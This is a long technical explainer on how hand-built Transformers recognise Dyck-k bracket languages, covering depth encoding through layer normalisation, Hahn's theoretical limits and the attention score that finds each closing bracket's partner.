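# Building a fixed-size Transformer that recognises Dyck-k bracket languages

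## The task: bracket strings, Transformers, and what counts as success

The formal language Dyck-k is the set of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. A Transformer is the type of neural network used in large language models. Its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, are normally learned from data. Since about 2020, a number of theorists have instead chosen the weights by hand and proved that the resulting network correctly decides whether any given string of brackets belongs to the language. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) constructs one such network, which has five layers and handles brackets nested to any depth.

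### Brackets, stacks and depth

Dyck-2 uses two types of bracket, such as round and square. It contains `([])`, `()[]` and the empty string. It does not contain `([)]`, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open, or `((`, because neither bracket closes. A short grammar generates exactly the strings in Dyck-2. Each is either empty or an opening bracket followed by a string in Dyck-2, the closing bracket of the same type and another string in Dyck-2.

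The usual test uses a stack, a pile on which only the top item is accessible. It reads the string from left to right and puts every opening bracket on the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top item, and it rejects the string if there is no item to remove or if the two brackets differ in type. After the last symbol, it accepts the string if the stack is empty.

| Symbols read | Stack for `([])` | Stack for `([)]` | Depth, both strings |
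|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | 1 |
| 2 | `([` | `([` | 2 |
| 3 | `(` | reject: `)` meets `[` | 1 |
| 4 | empty | | 0 |

Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets read so far, whatever their types. Until an error occurs, it equals the height of the stack. The last column of the table is the same for both strings, so depth alone cannot tell them apart. Keeping a separate count for each type is not enough either. In `([)]` the round count runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square count runs 0, 1, 1, 0, so neither goes negative and both end at zero. The strings that pass this weaker, type-by-type test form the language Shuffle-Dyck-k. Dyck-k is hard because each closing bracket must be compared with one particular earlier bracket, which may be far back in the string.

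For a network, it helps to split the membership test into two conditions. A string belongs to Dyck-k exactly when it is a valid prefix and its final depth is zero. A valid prefix is a string that can still be completed to a member, so `((` is one and `([)` is not. Every beginning of a valid prefix is also a valid prefix, so the prefix condition can be checked at each position. An opening bracket is always acceptable. A closing bracket at depth zero is always an error, and at depth one or more exactly one type of closing bracket is right. Both conditions are needed, since `((` is a valid prefix but ends at depth 2, while `([)]` and `)(` end at depth zero but are not valid prefixes.

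With only one type of bracket, counting is enough. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms into Transformer weights, gives two conditions for a string to be in Dyck-1: no prefix has more closing than opening brackets, and the whole string has equal numbers of each.

Theorists care about Dyck-k mainly because of a theorem that Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1959 about context-free languages, the ones that a grammar of recursive rules like the one above can generate. Every context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language by keeping only the strings that also belong to some regular language (one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can test), then replacing each symbol according to a fixed table. A variant of Dyck-2 is enough for this, as *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention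 Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) points out.

Success on Dyck-k shows that a network can handle nesting, but the theorem does not extend that success to other grammars. To test whether a string belongs to the derived language, one has to find a bracket string that could have produced it, and a network for Dyck-k does not do that search. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise even all regular languages.

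### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer works on a list of vectors, one for each symbol, or token, of the input. The embedding is the table that turns a token into its starting vector, and the network's width is the number of scalars in that vector. In Hayakawa and Sato's embedding, the first few entries encode the bracket type as a string of +1s and −1s. The next entry, openness, is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Then come an entry that flags the start token (a fixed symbol in front of the input, often written BOS), a constant 1, and a run of zeros that later layers use as scratch space. With four bracket types, an opening bracket of the type with code (−1, 1) gets the vector (−1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, …), and its closing partner differs only in the third entry. The start token's vector is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

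Many Transformers also add a positional encoding, a vector that depends on where the token stands. Hayakawa and Sato leave it out.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Three matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key. Soft attention converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

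weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum over j′ of exp(score(i, j′))

The output at position i is the average of all the values, weighted by these weights. Three scores of 0 give three weights of one third, which is a plain average. Scores of 0, 0 and 10 give the third position about 99.99 per cent of the weight. A designer can therefore sharpen attention by multiplying all scores by a large constant, and most soft-attention constructions for Dyck-k depend on this trick.

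Hard attention is the idealised limit in which all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position. If several positions tie for the highest score, one version picks the leftmost, and another, average-hard attention, divides the weight equally among them.

Under causal masking, position i attends only to itself and earlier positions. Language models need this because they predict each token from the ones before it. For bracket strings, masking also lets the network classify every prefix, since the vector at position i depends only on the first i symbols. In a network without positional encoding, the mask is the only source of information about order, because unmasked attention ignores the order of its inputs.

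After attention, a residual connection adds the output to the input vector, so nothing is overwritten by default. Designers of hand-made networks usually have each layer store its results in entries that are still zero. Yang and colleagues compare the resulting network to a straight-line program in which each layer sets a few variables and can read all the earlier ones.

The other half of each layer is a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies the ReLU function (which sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest unchanged), multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back through a second residual connection. ReLU blocks are well suited to sums, maxima and other functions made of finitely many straight pieces. They cannot produce a jump from 0 to 1, only a steep ramp, so the final yes-or-no output needs some care.

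Layer normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. With the settings Hayakawa and Sato use for their first layer, the vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), because the division removes any factor common to all the entries. They normalise inside the feed-forward block, straight after the first matrix, whereas most models normalise before or after the whole block. They could not establish whether their proofs need that placement.

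To test whether the placement harms an ordinary language model, they trained one 124-million-parameter model with each arrangement. On WikiText-103, their arrangement reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.17, against 19.11 and 19.44 for the two common arrangements. On OpenWebText it did somewhat worse, with 21.32 against 20.82 and 20.83. Because each model was trained only once, these results show little more than that the architecture is workable.

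### What the proof has to deliver

A constructive expressivity proof specifies every matrix of a network and shows by algebra that the output is correct for every possible input. It involves no data or training. The result is stronger than a good test score because it covers strings that nobody has tried, but weaker because it shows only that suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them.

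The statement "Transformers can process Dyck languages" can refer to quite different proved results in different papers. Four choices account for most of the difference.

What counts as success depends partly on the task. A recogniser reads the whole string and outputs a positive number if it belongs to the language and a negative number if it doesn't. A generator predicts the next symbol and must give probability only to symbols that keep the prefix valid. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) say a network generates a language if the language consists of exactly the strings in which the network gives every symbol at least a fixed probability. Hayakawa and Sato set a stricter standard, under which the network must approximate a given distribution over next symbols as closely as one likes.

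Under both definitions, a generator's predictions no longer matter after the first wrong bracket. Given `([`, it must give `)` almost no probability, but what it would predict after `([)` is irrelevant. A recogniser that receives `([)]` has to detect the error at the third symbol and still act on it at the fourth, when the depth is back at zero and the last bracket alone gives no reason to reject. This is one reason why Hayakawa and Sato's generator needs fewer layers than their recogniser. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) also constructs a generator, with two layers, a causal mask, a start token and no positional encoding, so its result does not show how many layers a recogniser needs.

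Dyck-(k,D) is the part of Dyck-k in which the nesting never goes deeper than D. Yao and colleagues argue that it is the better model of human language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. It is also much easier to recognise in principle. With two types of bracket and a depth limit of three, there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, so a machine with 15 states and a reject state is enough. For any fixed k and D the language is regular, and it belongs to a simpler subclass of the regular languages, the star-free languages, which *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) illustrates with bounded bracket languages. Without the depth limit, the number of possible stacks is infinite, so no finite-state machine can recognise the language.

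Whether a Transformer with hard attention can recognise Dyck-1 depends on how it handles tied attention scores. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that hard-attention networks cannot recognise even Dyck-1 if they pick just one of the tied positions. The recipe for Dyck-1 in *The Transformer Cookbook* also uses hard attention, but it works because it spreads the weight evenly over tied positions, which lets it average over the whole prefix and so count brackets. Soft attention can take the same average, since equal scores give equal weights.

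The remaining choice is how the weights may depend on input length. A uniform construction uses one set of weights that is correct at every length, while a non-uniform one uses a new set for each maximum length. Yang and colleagues accept both, but want designers to state how much computation it takes to produce the weights, because a designer with complete freedom to pick new weights for each length could encode the answers in them and so decide problems that no computer program can solve.

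Whether Yang and colleagues' Dyck-1 network recognises the language uniformly depends on whether the final check for zeros can happen outside the network. The network has two layers, and its weights do not depend on string length. At the last position it produces two numbers, one for prefix violations and one for the final balance, and both are zero if and only if the string is in Dyck-1. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) formally verifies this behaviour. The network does not output a yes or no itself, so something outside it must check for exact zeros. The smallest non-zero values shrink as strings get longer, so Yang and colleagues have to fix a maximum length in advance for the network itself to output 0 or 1.

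### The five-layer theorem

A network is fixed-size here if its number of layers and its width do not grow with the length of the input. The stack of unclosed brackets in a Dyck-k string can grow to half the string's length. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a single running state, so it has to fit the whole stack into that state. A Transformer keeps a vector for every token and can look back at any of them, so no single position needs to hold the stack.

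The width has to grow with k, but slowly. A code of +1s and −1s for k bracket types takes log2 k entries, rounded up, so eight types take 3 entries and a thousand types take 10. If each type had its own entry, a thousand types would take a thousand. In exact arithmetic one real number could store any of the k types, but the codes would get closer together as k grows. With ±1 codes, two different types differ by 2 in at least one entry, which a feed-forward block can detect easily. "Width O(log k)" means the width is at most some constant times log k once k is large.

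Hayakawa and Sato prove that for every k, there is a Transformer with five layers, width O(log k), causal masking, a start token and no positional encoding that recognises Dyck-k. It uses soft attention, has residual connections and layer normalisation in every layer, and handles brackets nested to any depth. A final linear map turns the vector at the last position into a single number, whose sign determines whether the string is accepted. Without the start token, they prove a weaker result, in which a larger network is correct with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

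As worded, the theorem provides one network for each k that works for strings of every length. The proof fully supports this for the layers and the width, but not for the weights. At several points it uses a "sufficiently large" constant to sharpen the attention, and the size required depends on the input, because the network represents depths as angles that get closer together as the nesting gets deeper. The proof also assumes real numbers of infinite precision, which Hayakawa and Sato list among its limitations. The network it constructs has the same shape for all inputs, but its largest weights have to increase with the length of the longest string it must handle.

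## Counting depth with one attention layer

The first three layers of Hayakawa and Sato's network only count. The second layer finds the depth at every position, and the first and third are small variations on it. Attention helps with counting because it combines information from many positions, but it returns averages, which the network must convert back into counts.

### An average in place of a sum

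Let o_j be the openness entry of the j-th bracket (+1 or −1), so that the depth d_i is the sum of o_1 to o_i. Suppose every query and every key is the number 1, and every value is the bracket's openness. All scores are then equal, so under causal masking position i gives weight 1/i to itself and to each earlier position. The output is

(o_1 + o_2 + … + o_i) / i = d_i / i

Attention returns the correct sum divided by the position, because softmax weights add up to 1. This kind of division is unavoidable. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) shows that when a single attention head processes a string of bits, each number it outputs at the last position is a ratio of two weighted counts, whatever the head's weights are.

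The quotient is an unreliable measure of depth because it also depends on position. Depth 1 gives 1 at position 1, 1/3 at position 3 and 1/101 at position 101, and depth 2 at position 6 also gives 1/3. Only the quotient's sign (positive, negative or zero) is reliable. This is enough for Dyck-1, but with more bracket types the network has to compare the depths at different positions.

Multiplying by i would undo the division, but a ReLU block cannot multiply two varying numbers, because its output is piecewise linear. Yang and colleagues note that even a smoother activation function gives only an approximate product. A more basic obstacle, which they also cite, is that every number inside a Transformer with bounded positional encodings stays bounded however long the input, even with layer normalisation. Depth in Dyck-k has no upper limit, so no entry can hold d itself at all input lengths.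 The network needs a bounded code for depth that doesn't change with position.

### Hahn's two results

The shrinking quotient is an example of a general limit. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019, journal version 2020), Hahn proved one result for hard attention and another for soft attention, under different assumptions.

Hahn's hard-attention result applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and heads, where each head attends to just one position even when several tie for the highest score. Hahn assumes nothing about the activation functions or the size of the weights. For any fraction C below 1 and long enough inputs, one can fix some of the input symbols, leaving at least a fraction C of them free, so that the output depends on at most c of the free symbols, where c does not grow with input length. The proof chooses the fixed symbols so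 that they get the highest attention scores. Heads that attend to them ignore nearly everything else, and repeating this step removes the layers one at a time.

To apply this to Dyck-1, Hahn fixes the first fifth of the string as opening brackets and the last fifth as closing brackets, then uses the theorem with C = 0.9. At least half the string is still free, and some ways of filling it in give a balanced string. Flipping a free bracket that does not affect the output makes such a string unbalanced, but the network gives the same answer for both strings, so it is wrong on one of them. The network therefore cannot recognise Dyck-1, and so cannot recognise Dyck-2 either.

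This argument fails for soft attention, where every position gets some weight. For this case, Hahn proves that changing a single symbol other than the last changes the vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n, the length of the input. The constant depends on the weight matrices and the number of layers, which don't change with n. The lemma assumes that the feed-forward map is Lipschitz, which means that the change in its output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

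The proof follows the change through the network. Because the weights are fixed and the inputs bounded, all attention scores lie between −A and A for some A, so no position can receive an attention weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). The changed symbol reaches other positions only through weights of this size, and the feed-forward block multiplies the effect by at most a fixed factor. The number of layers is also fixed, so the total change is still of order 1/n. The averaging count has the same scaling, since flipping one bracket changes the sum by 2 and the average at the last position by 2/n.

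If the last unclosed bracket in a long prefix is round, `)` may come next and `]` may not. Changing that bracket to a square one reverses the rule, but changes the network's predictions only by an amount of order 1/n. In the limit, the network can do no better than guess between the two closing types, which gives a cross-entropy (the usual training loss, which penalises low probability on the symbol that follows) of at least log 2. A perfect predictor would have zero loss on that choice, because the prefix determines the correct type. Hahn shows that for strings drawn from a simple random grammar for Dyck-2, the loss stays above the optimum by a constant, however long the strings get.

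The lemma does not rule out a recogniser, however. A network that outputs +1/n for members and −1/n for all other strings would satisfy both the lemma and the definition of recognition. Hahn explains that he could not prove more because a similar limit on accuracy for evaluating logical formulas would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory. He also notes that for any fixed maximum length, a network with perfect accuracy exists, although its heads, layers or weights must grow with that length.

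### A second number with the same denominator

The quotient d_i/i is ambiguous only because nothing else at position i reveals the denominator. If the position also holds a known constant divided by i, the ratio of the two numbers determines the depth, and layer normalisation can take that ratio.

In the second layer of the five-layer network, the start token supplies the constant. Every query is 1. The key is a number a at the start token and 0 at every bracket, so the scores are a and 0. Position i attends to the start token and i brackets, so the softmax denominator is e^a + i. The start token receives weight e^a/(e^a + i), and each bracket receives 1/(e^a + i).

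The value has two entries, one that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere, and one that holds the openness, which is 0 at the start token. Attention therefore returns

(e^a, d_i) / (e^a + i)

This pair can be pictured as an arrow in the plane. The denominator affects the arrow's length but not its direction. Rescaling the arrow to length 1 gives

(cos θ, sin θ), where θ(d) = arctan(d / e^a)

The normalised pair does not depend on position. With e^a = 10, for example, depth 3 gives (0.769, 0.231) at position 3 and (0.092, 0.028) at position 99. Scaling either pair to unit length gives (0.958, 0.287).

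The rescaling happens inside the feed-forward block. The first matrix maps the pair (u, v) to u, −u, v and −v. RMS layer normalisation then divides these by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies them by a constant that the designer sets. Setting this constant to the square root of 2/width gives exactly cos θ, −cos θ, sin θ and −sin θ. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero.

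Rectification alone would lose the sine of a negative depth, which occurs in strings with too many closing brackets. The second matrix therefore subtracts the rectified copy of −sin θ from the rectified copy of sin θ, which recovers sin θ whatever its sign. The cosine is always positive, so rectification leaves it unchanged, but the normalisation still needs its negated copy. Without that copy, the normalisation would count v² twice and u² only once, and the vector would have the wrong length.

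The depth angle is 0 at depth 0, rises towards 90 degrees as the nesting deepens and is negative for negative depths. Different depths always have different angles, so the dot product of two codes, which is the cosine of the difference between their angles, equals 1 only if the depths are equal. The tangent of the gap between depth d and depth d + 1 is

e^a / (e^(2a) + d(d + 1))

Neither i nor n appears in this expression, so depths 4 and 5 are as far apart in a string of a million brackets as in a string of ten. The gap still shrinks, but now with nesting depth. It falls roughly as e^a/d² at large d, and a Dyck-k string of length n can reach depth n/2. The choice of a determines which depths are well separated, and therefore how large the weights in later layers must be.

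The weights of this counting layer do not depend on the length of the string. In exact arithmetic, any fixed a gives a correct and unambiguous depth code at every length, so the layer is strictly uniform.

### The position code and depth plus one

The first layer uses the same scores but a different value. Each bracket now contributes 1, whether it opens or closes, so the sum of openness becomes the bracket count i. Attention returns (e^a, i)/(e^a + i), and normalisation gives the point on the circle at angle φ(i) = arctan(i/e^a). A later position always has a larger angle, which lets the fourth layer select the nearest of several candidates. Since i is never negative, this layer does not need the copies of opposite sign. The network thus gets a positional encoding from the start token and the causal mask.

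The third layer computes the code for depth plus one. Depth here includes the current bracket, so in `()` the opening bracket has depth 1 and the closing bracket has depth 0. A closing bracket at depth d therefore matches an opening bracket at depth d + 1, and finding that bracket by dot product requires the code for d + 1.

Only one weight in the layer changes. The start token, which previously contributed nothing to the second sum, now has the value e^(−a) in that sum. Its attention weight is e^a/(e^a + i), so it contributes 1/(e^a + i), the same as one opening bracket. The numerator becomes d_i + 1, and the result is the point at angle θ(d_i + 1).

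The three counts use three layers so that they can be normalised separately. Since the scores are identical, a single head could gather all the sums at once, but each feed-forward block has only one layer normalisation, which divides the whole vector by one number. If the depth pair and the position pair shared a block, that number would depend on both i and d, and the depth code would again vary with position.

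The third layer relies more on its normalisation than on its attention. Adding e^(−a) times the cosine to the sine of θ(d) gives a vector that points exactly in the direction θ(d + 1) but has the wrong length, which normalisation corrects. A second feed-forward block could therefore replace the third layer without counting again. The three-layer generator does not compute d + 1, because it searches for an earlier token at the same depth.

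### The bounded-depth version of 2021

Yao and colleagues introduced the depth angle in this setting, for the bounded language Dyck-(k,D). Their attention is uniform and yields d_i/i. The companion value is 1/i, which they take from an extra attention head or from an additional positional encoding. From these two numbers a linear map makes d_i/i and (D + 2 − d_i)/i, and normalisation turns this pair into the sine and cosine of

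θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

For depths from 0 to D + 1, the angles cover most of a quarter circle. The dot product of two codes is 1 if the depths agree and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they differ. This gap depends only on D, so later layers can use a constant margin to compare depths.

The construction uses standard layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation. The vector also contains the negative of each number, so the mean is zero and the subtraction has no effect.

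| | Five-layer network | Bounded-depth network (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | a at the start token, 0 elsewhere | equal everywhere |
| Partner of d in the pair | e^a | D + 2 − d |
| Depth angle | arctan(d / e^a) | arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)) |
| Position | arctan(i / e^a), from layer 1 | i/n, given with the input |
| Depth below 0 or above D | keeps its own angle | clipped and flagged as an error |

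The last row matters only for recognition. A recogniser may receive strings that go below zero or deeper than D, and D + 2 − d is zero or negative from depth D + 2 onwards. The recogniser therefore clips the depth before normalising, with three applications of max(·, 0). Everything stays in units of 1/i:

- x = max(d/i + 1/i, 0)
- y = max((D + 2)/i − x, 0)
- z = max((D + 2)/i − y, 0)

The result z is a clipped depth divided by i, where the clipped depth is 0 for every negative depth, d + 1 for depths from 0 to D, and D + 2 for anything deeper. After normalisation, the two kinds of error, negative depth and depth above D, are at the ends of the quarter circle, where the sine is 0 or 1. Every legal depth lies strictly between them, so a feed-forward block can detect an error from the sine alone. Since e^a does not vary with depth, the later network does not break down in this way and needs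 no clipping.

Yao and colleagues also extend their generator to Dyck-k without a depth limit by replacing D with n. The angle becomes arctan(d/(n + 2 − d)), the guaranteed gap between dot products shrinks to 1/(10n²), and the positional encoding must supply i/n³, i/n and n. Their method for computing n/i contains a slip. It gives every position the value n, so uniform attention returns n rather than n/i. Giving n to the start token alone, and 0 to the brackets, fixes this. Yang and colleagues describe the same use of a special token. With one such token at the start and uniform attention over the prefix, position i can compute 1/(i + 1).

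### Why the bound no longer applies

Hahn's lemma assumes a fixed Lipschitz factor, and normalisation breaks this assumption. Before rescaling, the arrow at position i has length √(e^(2a) + d²)/(e^a + i). To bring it to length 1, the layer multiplies it by the inverse of that length, which at depth zero is (e^a + i)/e^a. This factor grows linearly with i. The lemma's bound of order 1/n is therefore multiplied by a factor of order n, and the product need not shrink as n grows. Flipping a bracket changes d by 2 and moves the depth angle by the same amount regardless of the position at which the network reads it. Yao and colleagues gave this explanation for their own construction.

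*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses the same device to recognise PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. PARITY is hard for an averaging network because flipping any single bit changes the answer. The first of the network's two layers averages the bits to get k/n, where k is the number of 1s, and keeps 1/n from a special token as the companion value. A feed-forward block then writes 1/n at position k and 0 at all others. The second attention layer tests whether k is even or odd.

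Without layer normalisation, this network classifies every string correctly, but its margin shrinks toward zero as n grows. For even n, its output has magnitude 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant the designer chooses. With c = 1 and n = 100, the network accepts a string with a probability of about 0.50004. The cross-entropy approaches 1 bit per string, the same as random guessing.

Chiang and Cholak then add a layer that reduces the final vector to the output s, its negative and zeros. As in the depth count, storing each value with its negative makes the mean zero, so subtracting the mean during normalisation changes nothing. Normalisation then turns s into a fixed positive or negative number that depends only on its sign, and a large enough output weight makes the loss arbitrarily small.

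Software implementations of layer normalisation add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. With ε above zero, the normalisation is Lipschitz again and Hahn's lemma holds, including for the bracket networks. Chiang and Cholak measured the effect on 1,000 random strings at each length. The loss did not depend on length when ε was 0, but with ε above zero it was only lower than with no normalisation and still rose towards 1 bit as the strings got longer.

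Adding ε to the normalisation preserves the direction of the depth code's arrow, but the arrow no longer reaches length 1. With a width of 32 and the common setting ε = 10^(−5), the arrow at depth zero falls to about 0.71 of its proper length by position 78·e^a, and beyond that it shrinks roughly as 1/i. Raising a delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Hayakawa and Sato define their normalisation without ε, and the exact cancellation depends on that.

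Hahn's proof also assumes a fixed bound A on attention scores, which a designer can drop. Chiang and Cholak do this for FIRST, the set of bit strings that begin with 1. With bounded scores, the weight a head gives the first symbol falls towards zero as the string grows. If the network multiplies all its scores by log n, that weight stays above one half. The start token's weight in the depth count, e^a/(e^a + i), would likewise not vanish if a grew like log n. The depth layer works with bounded scores, but the large constants that sharpen attention in later layers rely on dropping the bound.

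For this reason, it is doubtful how much we can learn about real Transformers from Hahn's lemma. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) points out that bounds of this type make even FIRST look difficult, although Transformers learn it well, and argues that the bounds underpredict what the architecture can do. It attributes the difficulty of sensitive functions to training instead. Some settings of the weights compute highly sensitive functions, but these settings are isolated, and tiny changes to them make the function much less sensitive.

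Chiang and Cholak saw signs of this in their network, where the loss oscillates rapidly as the weight that computes k/n moves away from its correct value of 1. Standard training never found a solution to PARITY. Their networks learned FIRST, but those trained on short strings often failed on long ones until Chiang and Cholak scaled the attention scores by log n.

Layer normalisation without ε is not essential, at least for PARITY. Kozachinskiy and colleagues list it among the impractical assumptions of earlier constructions, and build a four-layer network with soft attention and no layer normalisation. They also prove that one layer is not enough for PARITY. They count the network as correct if the right answer has the highest probability, so its margin may shrink as inputs get longer, as Hahn's lemma suggests.

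### Counting without a start token

The start token supplies the constant in the pair and is the only token that the network can recognise as the beginning. Without it, uniform attention still returns d_i/i, but there is no second value with the same denominator, because the average of a constant over the prefix is just the constant.

Hayakawa and Sato prove that a single layer can often make a substitute, a signal that is 1 at the first position and 0 at every other. Their Proposition 6 assumes that the first two tokens of the string are different and that, in some subspace, the token embeddings all differ and have the same length.

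Under causal masking, the first position can attend only to itself, so a uniform average there returns its own embedding at full length. If all embeddings have the same length and the first two tokens differ, the average at every later position is shorter, because it mixes at least two different vectors. The length of the average therefore distinguishes the first position from all later ones.

The proviso about the first two tokens is unavoidable. Suppose a string begins with `((` and the network has neither a start token nor a positional encoding. Position 1 attends to one vector and position 2 to two identical copies of it, so attention returns the same result at both positions, in this layer and every later one. No choice of weights can therefore give a signal of 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 2.

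With this substitute for the start token, Corollary 1 gives a nine-layer network that recognises Dyck-k with probability at least 1 − 1/k. Drawing bracket types independently and uniformly gives the same bound, because the second bracket then repeats the first with probability at most 1/k. The guarantee is above 99 per cent for 128 types, 50 per cent for two types, and zero for Dyck-1.

The network is deterministic, so running it again on a string it gets wrong gives the same result. The guarantee excludes strings that open with the same bracket twice, such as `(())`. A matching result for prediction uses seven layers and also covers only strings whose first two symbols differ. Adding a start token before the input removes the restriction and saves four layers in each case.

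## Finding the partner of each closing bracket

After three layers, each position holds its bracket's type code and openness, a position code, and codes for its depth d and for d + 1. A closing bracket is correct if the opening bracket it closes, its partner, has the same type. The fourth layer therefore has to copy the partner's type code to the closing bracket's position. The textbook algorithm finds the partner at the top of a stack, but the network can identify it by depth and distance, as the nearest earlier opening bracket at the matching depth.

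### Why depth and distance are enough

Think of the stack as a row of numbered slots. An opening bracket that raises the depth to h goes into slot h, and a closing bracket that lowers the depth to d empties slot d + 1. The string `{}[()]` uses two slots:

| Position | Symbol | Depth | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{` | 1 | `{` | |
| 2 | `}` | 0 | | |
| 3 | `[` | 1 | `[` | |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | `[` | `(` |
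| 5 | `)` | 1 | `[` | |
| 6 | `]` | 0 | | |

The fourth layer relies on a lemma about a closing bracket that directly follows a valid prefix. Let d be the depth after the closing bracket. If d is 0 or more, its partner is the nearest earlier opening bracket at depth d + 1. If d is −1, the closing bracket has no partner, and no earlier opening bracket has depth 0.

When d is 0 or more, the depth just before the closing bracket is d + 1, so the closing bracket empties slot d + 1. Only opening brackets at depth d + 1 go into that slot. Let j be the position of the latest one. If an earlier closing bracket had removed it, the depth would have dropped to d after j. Since the depth changes by one at a time and is d + 1 again just before the current bracket, a later opening bracket must have raised it from d to d + 1, which contradicts the choice of j. So the bracket at j is still in the slot, and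 it is the partner.

If d is −1, the depth before the closing bracket is 0 and the stack is empty. In a valid prefix, every opening bracket has depth at least 1 because the depth before it is at least 0, so a search for an opening bracket at depth 0 finds nothing.

In the table, `]` at position 6 has depth 0, and the opening brackets at depth 1 are `{` and `[`. The nearer one, `[`, is the partner. Depth is needed to rule out `(`, which is closer, and distance is needed to rule out `{`, which has already been closed.

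The search ignores bracket types. In `([)]`, the lemma correctly pairs `)` with `[`, and the error shows up only when the two types are compared.

The lemma does not cover positions after the first error. In `)()` the depths are −1, 0 and −1, so the network matches the last bracket with the `(` at depth 0 and accepts it as correct. As Hayakawa and Sato point out, this does no harm. Everything before the first error is a valid prefix, so the network detects that error, and one failed position is enough to reject the string.

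By the same argument, at any point in a valid prefix, slot h of the stack holds the latest opening bracket at depth h, for every h up to the current depth. The token vectors therefore already contain the whole stack, and the Transformer needs to look up only one slot for each closing bracket.

### The attention score, term by term

In the fourth layer, the score that position i gives to position j has three parts and two positive constants, C1 and C2:

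score(i, j) = C2 · (C1 · depth term + position term + C1 · start term)

Because a score is a dot product, each term must be a sum of products in which one factor depends only on i and the other only on j. The terms therefore can't include a direct instruction such as "if the depths match, add 1", and have to imitate it with cosines and flags.

With o for openness, which is 0 at the start token, and s for the start flag, the depth term is

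cos(θ(d_i + 1) − θ(d_j)) + (1 − cos θ(d_i + 1)) · s_j + (o_j + s_j − 1)

The first cosine is the dot product of the code for d_i + 1, stored at position i, and the code for d_j, stored at position j. It equals 1 only if d_j = d_i + 1. Alone, it would also select closing brackets at that depth. The bracketed sum at the end excludes them because it is 0 for opening brackets and the start token but −2 for closing brackets.

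The part in the middle affects only the start token. The start token has depth 0, so its cosine is cos θ(d_i + 1), and the middle part adds exactly what is missing from 1. The depth term thus takes these values:

| Token at position j | Depth term |
|---|---|
| Start token | 1 |
| Opening bracket at depth d_i + 1 | 1 |
| Opening bracket at any other depth | below 1 |
| Closing bracket | −1 or less |

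The position term is −sin(φ(i) − φ(j)), which expands into products of the two position codes: cos φ(i) sin φ(j) − sin φ(i) cos φ(j). The angle φ grows with position and stays below 90 degrees, so the term is 0 when j = i and falls towards −1 as j moves further back. The nearest bracket at the right depth therefore gets the highest score. In Hayakawa and Sato's example, `[()]{}`, the last bracket has two candidates at depth 1, and the position term is higher for `{` than for `[`.

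A cosine of the same angle difference would rank the positions in the same order, but it would barely separate two late positions whose angles are nearly equal. This is because the cosine is almost flat near zero, where the sine is steepest.

The start token serves as a fallback. It satisfies the depth condition for every query, but its angle is 0, so its position term is lower than that of any bracket and any real partner outscores it.

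The start term, (o_i − s_i + 1) · s_j, is 2 if i holds an opening bracket and j holds the start token. It is 0 for every other pair of positions holding brackets or the start token. (The list of cases in the printed proof assigns the 2 to closing brackets, but the formula and the rest of the argument assign it to opening ones.) An opening bracket has no partner to check, so this term directs its attention to the start token. The recogniser would still be correct without this term, because the test in the next step accepts every opening bracket, whatever type code it receives.

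### Why the score needs two constants

With C1 = 1, the position term can overrule the depth term. Take the last bracket of `{}[()]`, and let e^a = 1, so that the depth and position angles are arctan(d) and arctan(i). The start term is 0 for a closing bracket, which leaves these scores before the multiplication by C2:

| Position | Token | Depth term | Position term | Score, C1 = 1 | Score, C1 = 20 |
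|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | 1 | −0.986 | 0.014 | 19.014 |
| 1 | `{` | 1 | −0.581 | 0.419 | 19.419 |
| 2 | `}` | −1.293 | −0.294 | −1.587 | −26.152 |
| 3 | `[` | 1 | −0.156 | 0.844 | 19.844 |
| 4 | `(` | 0.949 | −0.080 | 0.869 | 18.894 |
| 5 | `)` | −1 | −0.032 | −1.032 | −20.032 |
| 6 | `]` | −1.293 | 0 | −1.293 | −25.858 |

With C1 = 1, `(` scores highest because it is one step closer than the true partner `[`, even though its depth is wrong. With C1 = 20, `(` loses more for its depth than it gains for its position, so `[` scores highest.

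The position term varies by less than 1, so it cannot outweigh the depth term if C1 · (1 − cos(θ(d_i + 1) − θ(d_j))) is at least 1 whenever d_i + 1 ≠ d_j. The condition printed in the proof, C1 · cos(θ(d_i) − θ(d_j)) > 1, is a slip, because a large cosine at the wrong depth brings that bracket's score closer to the correct one's.

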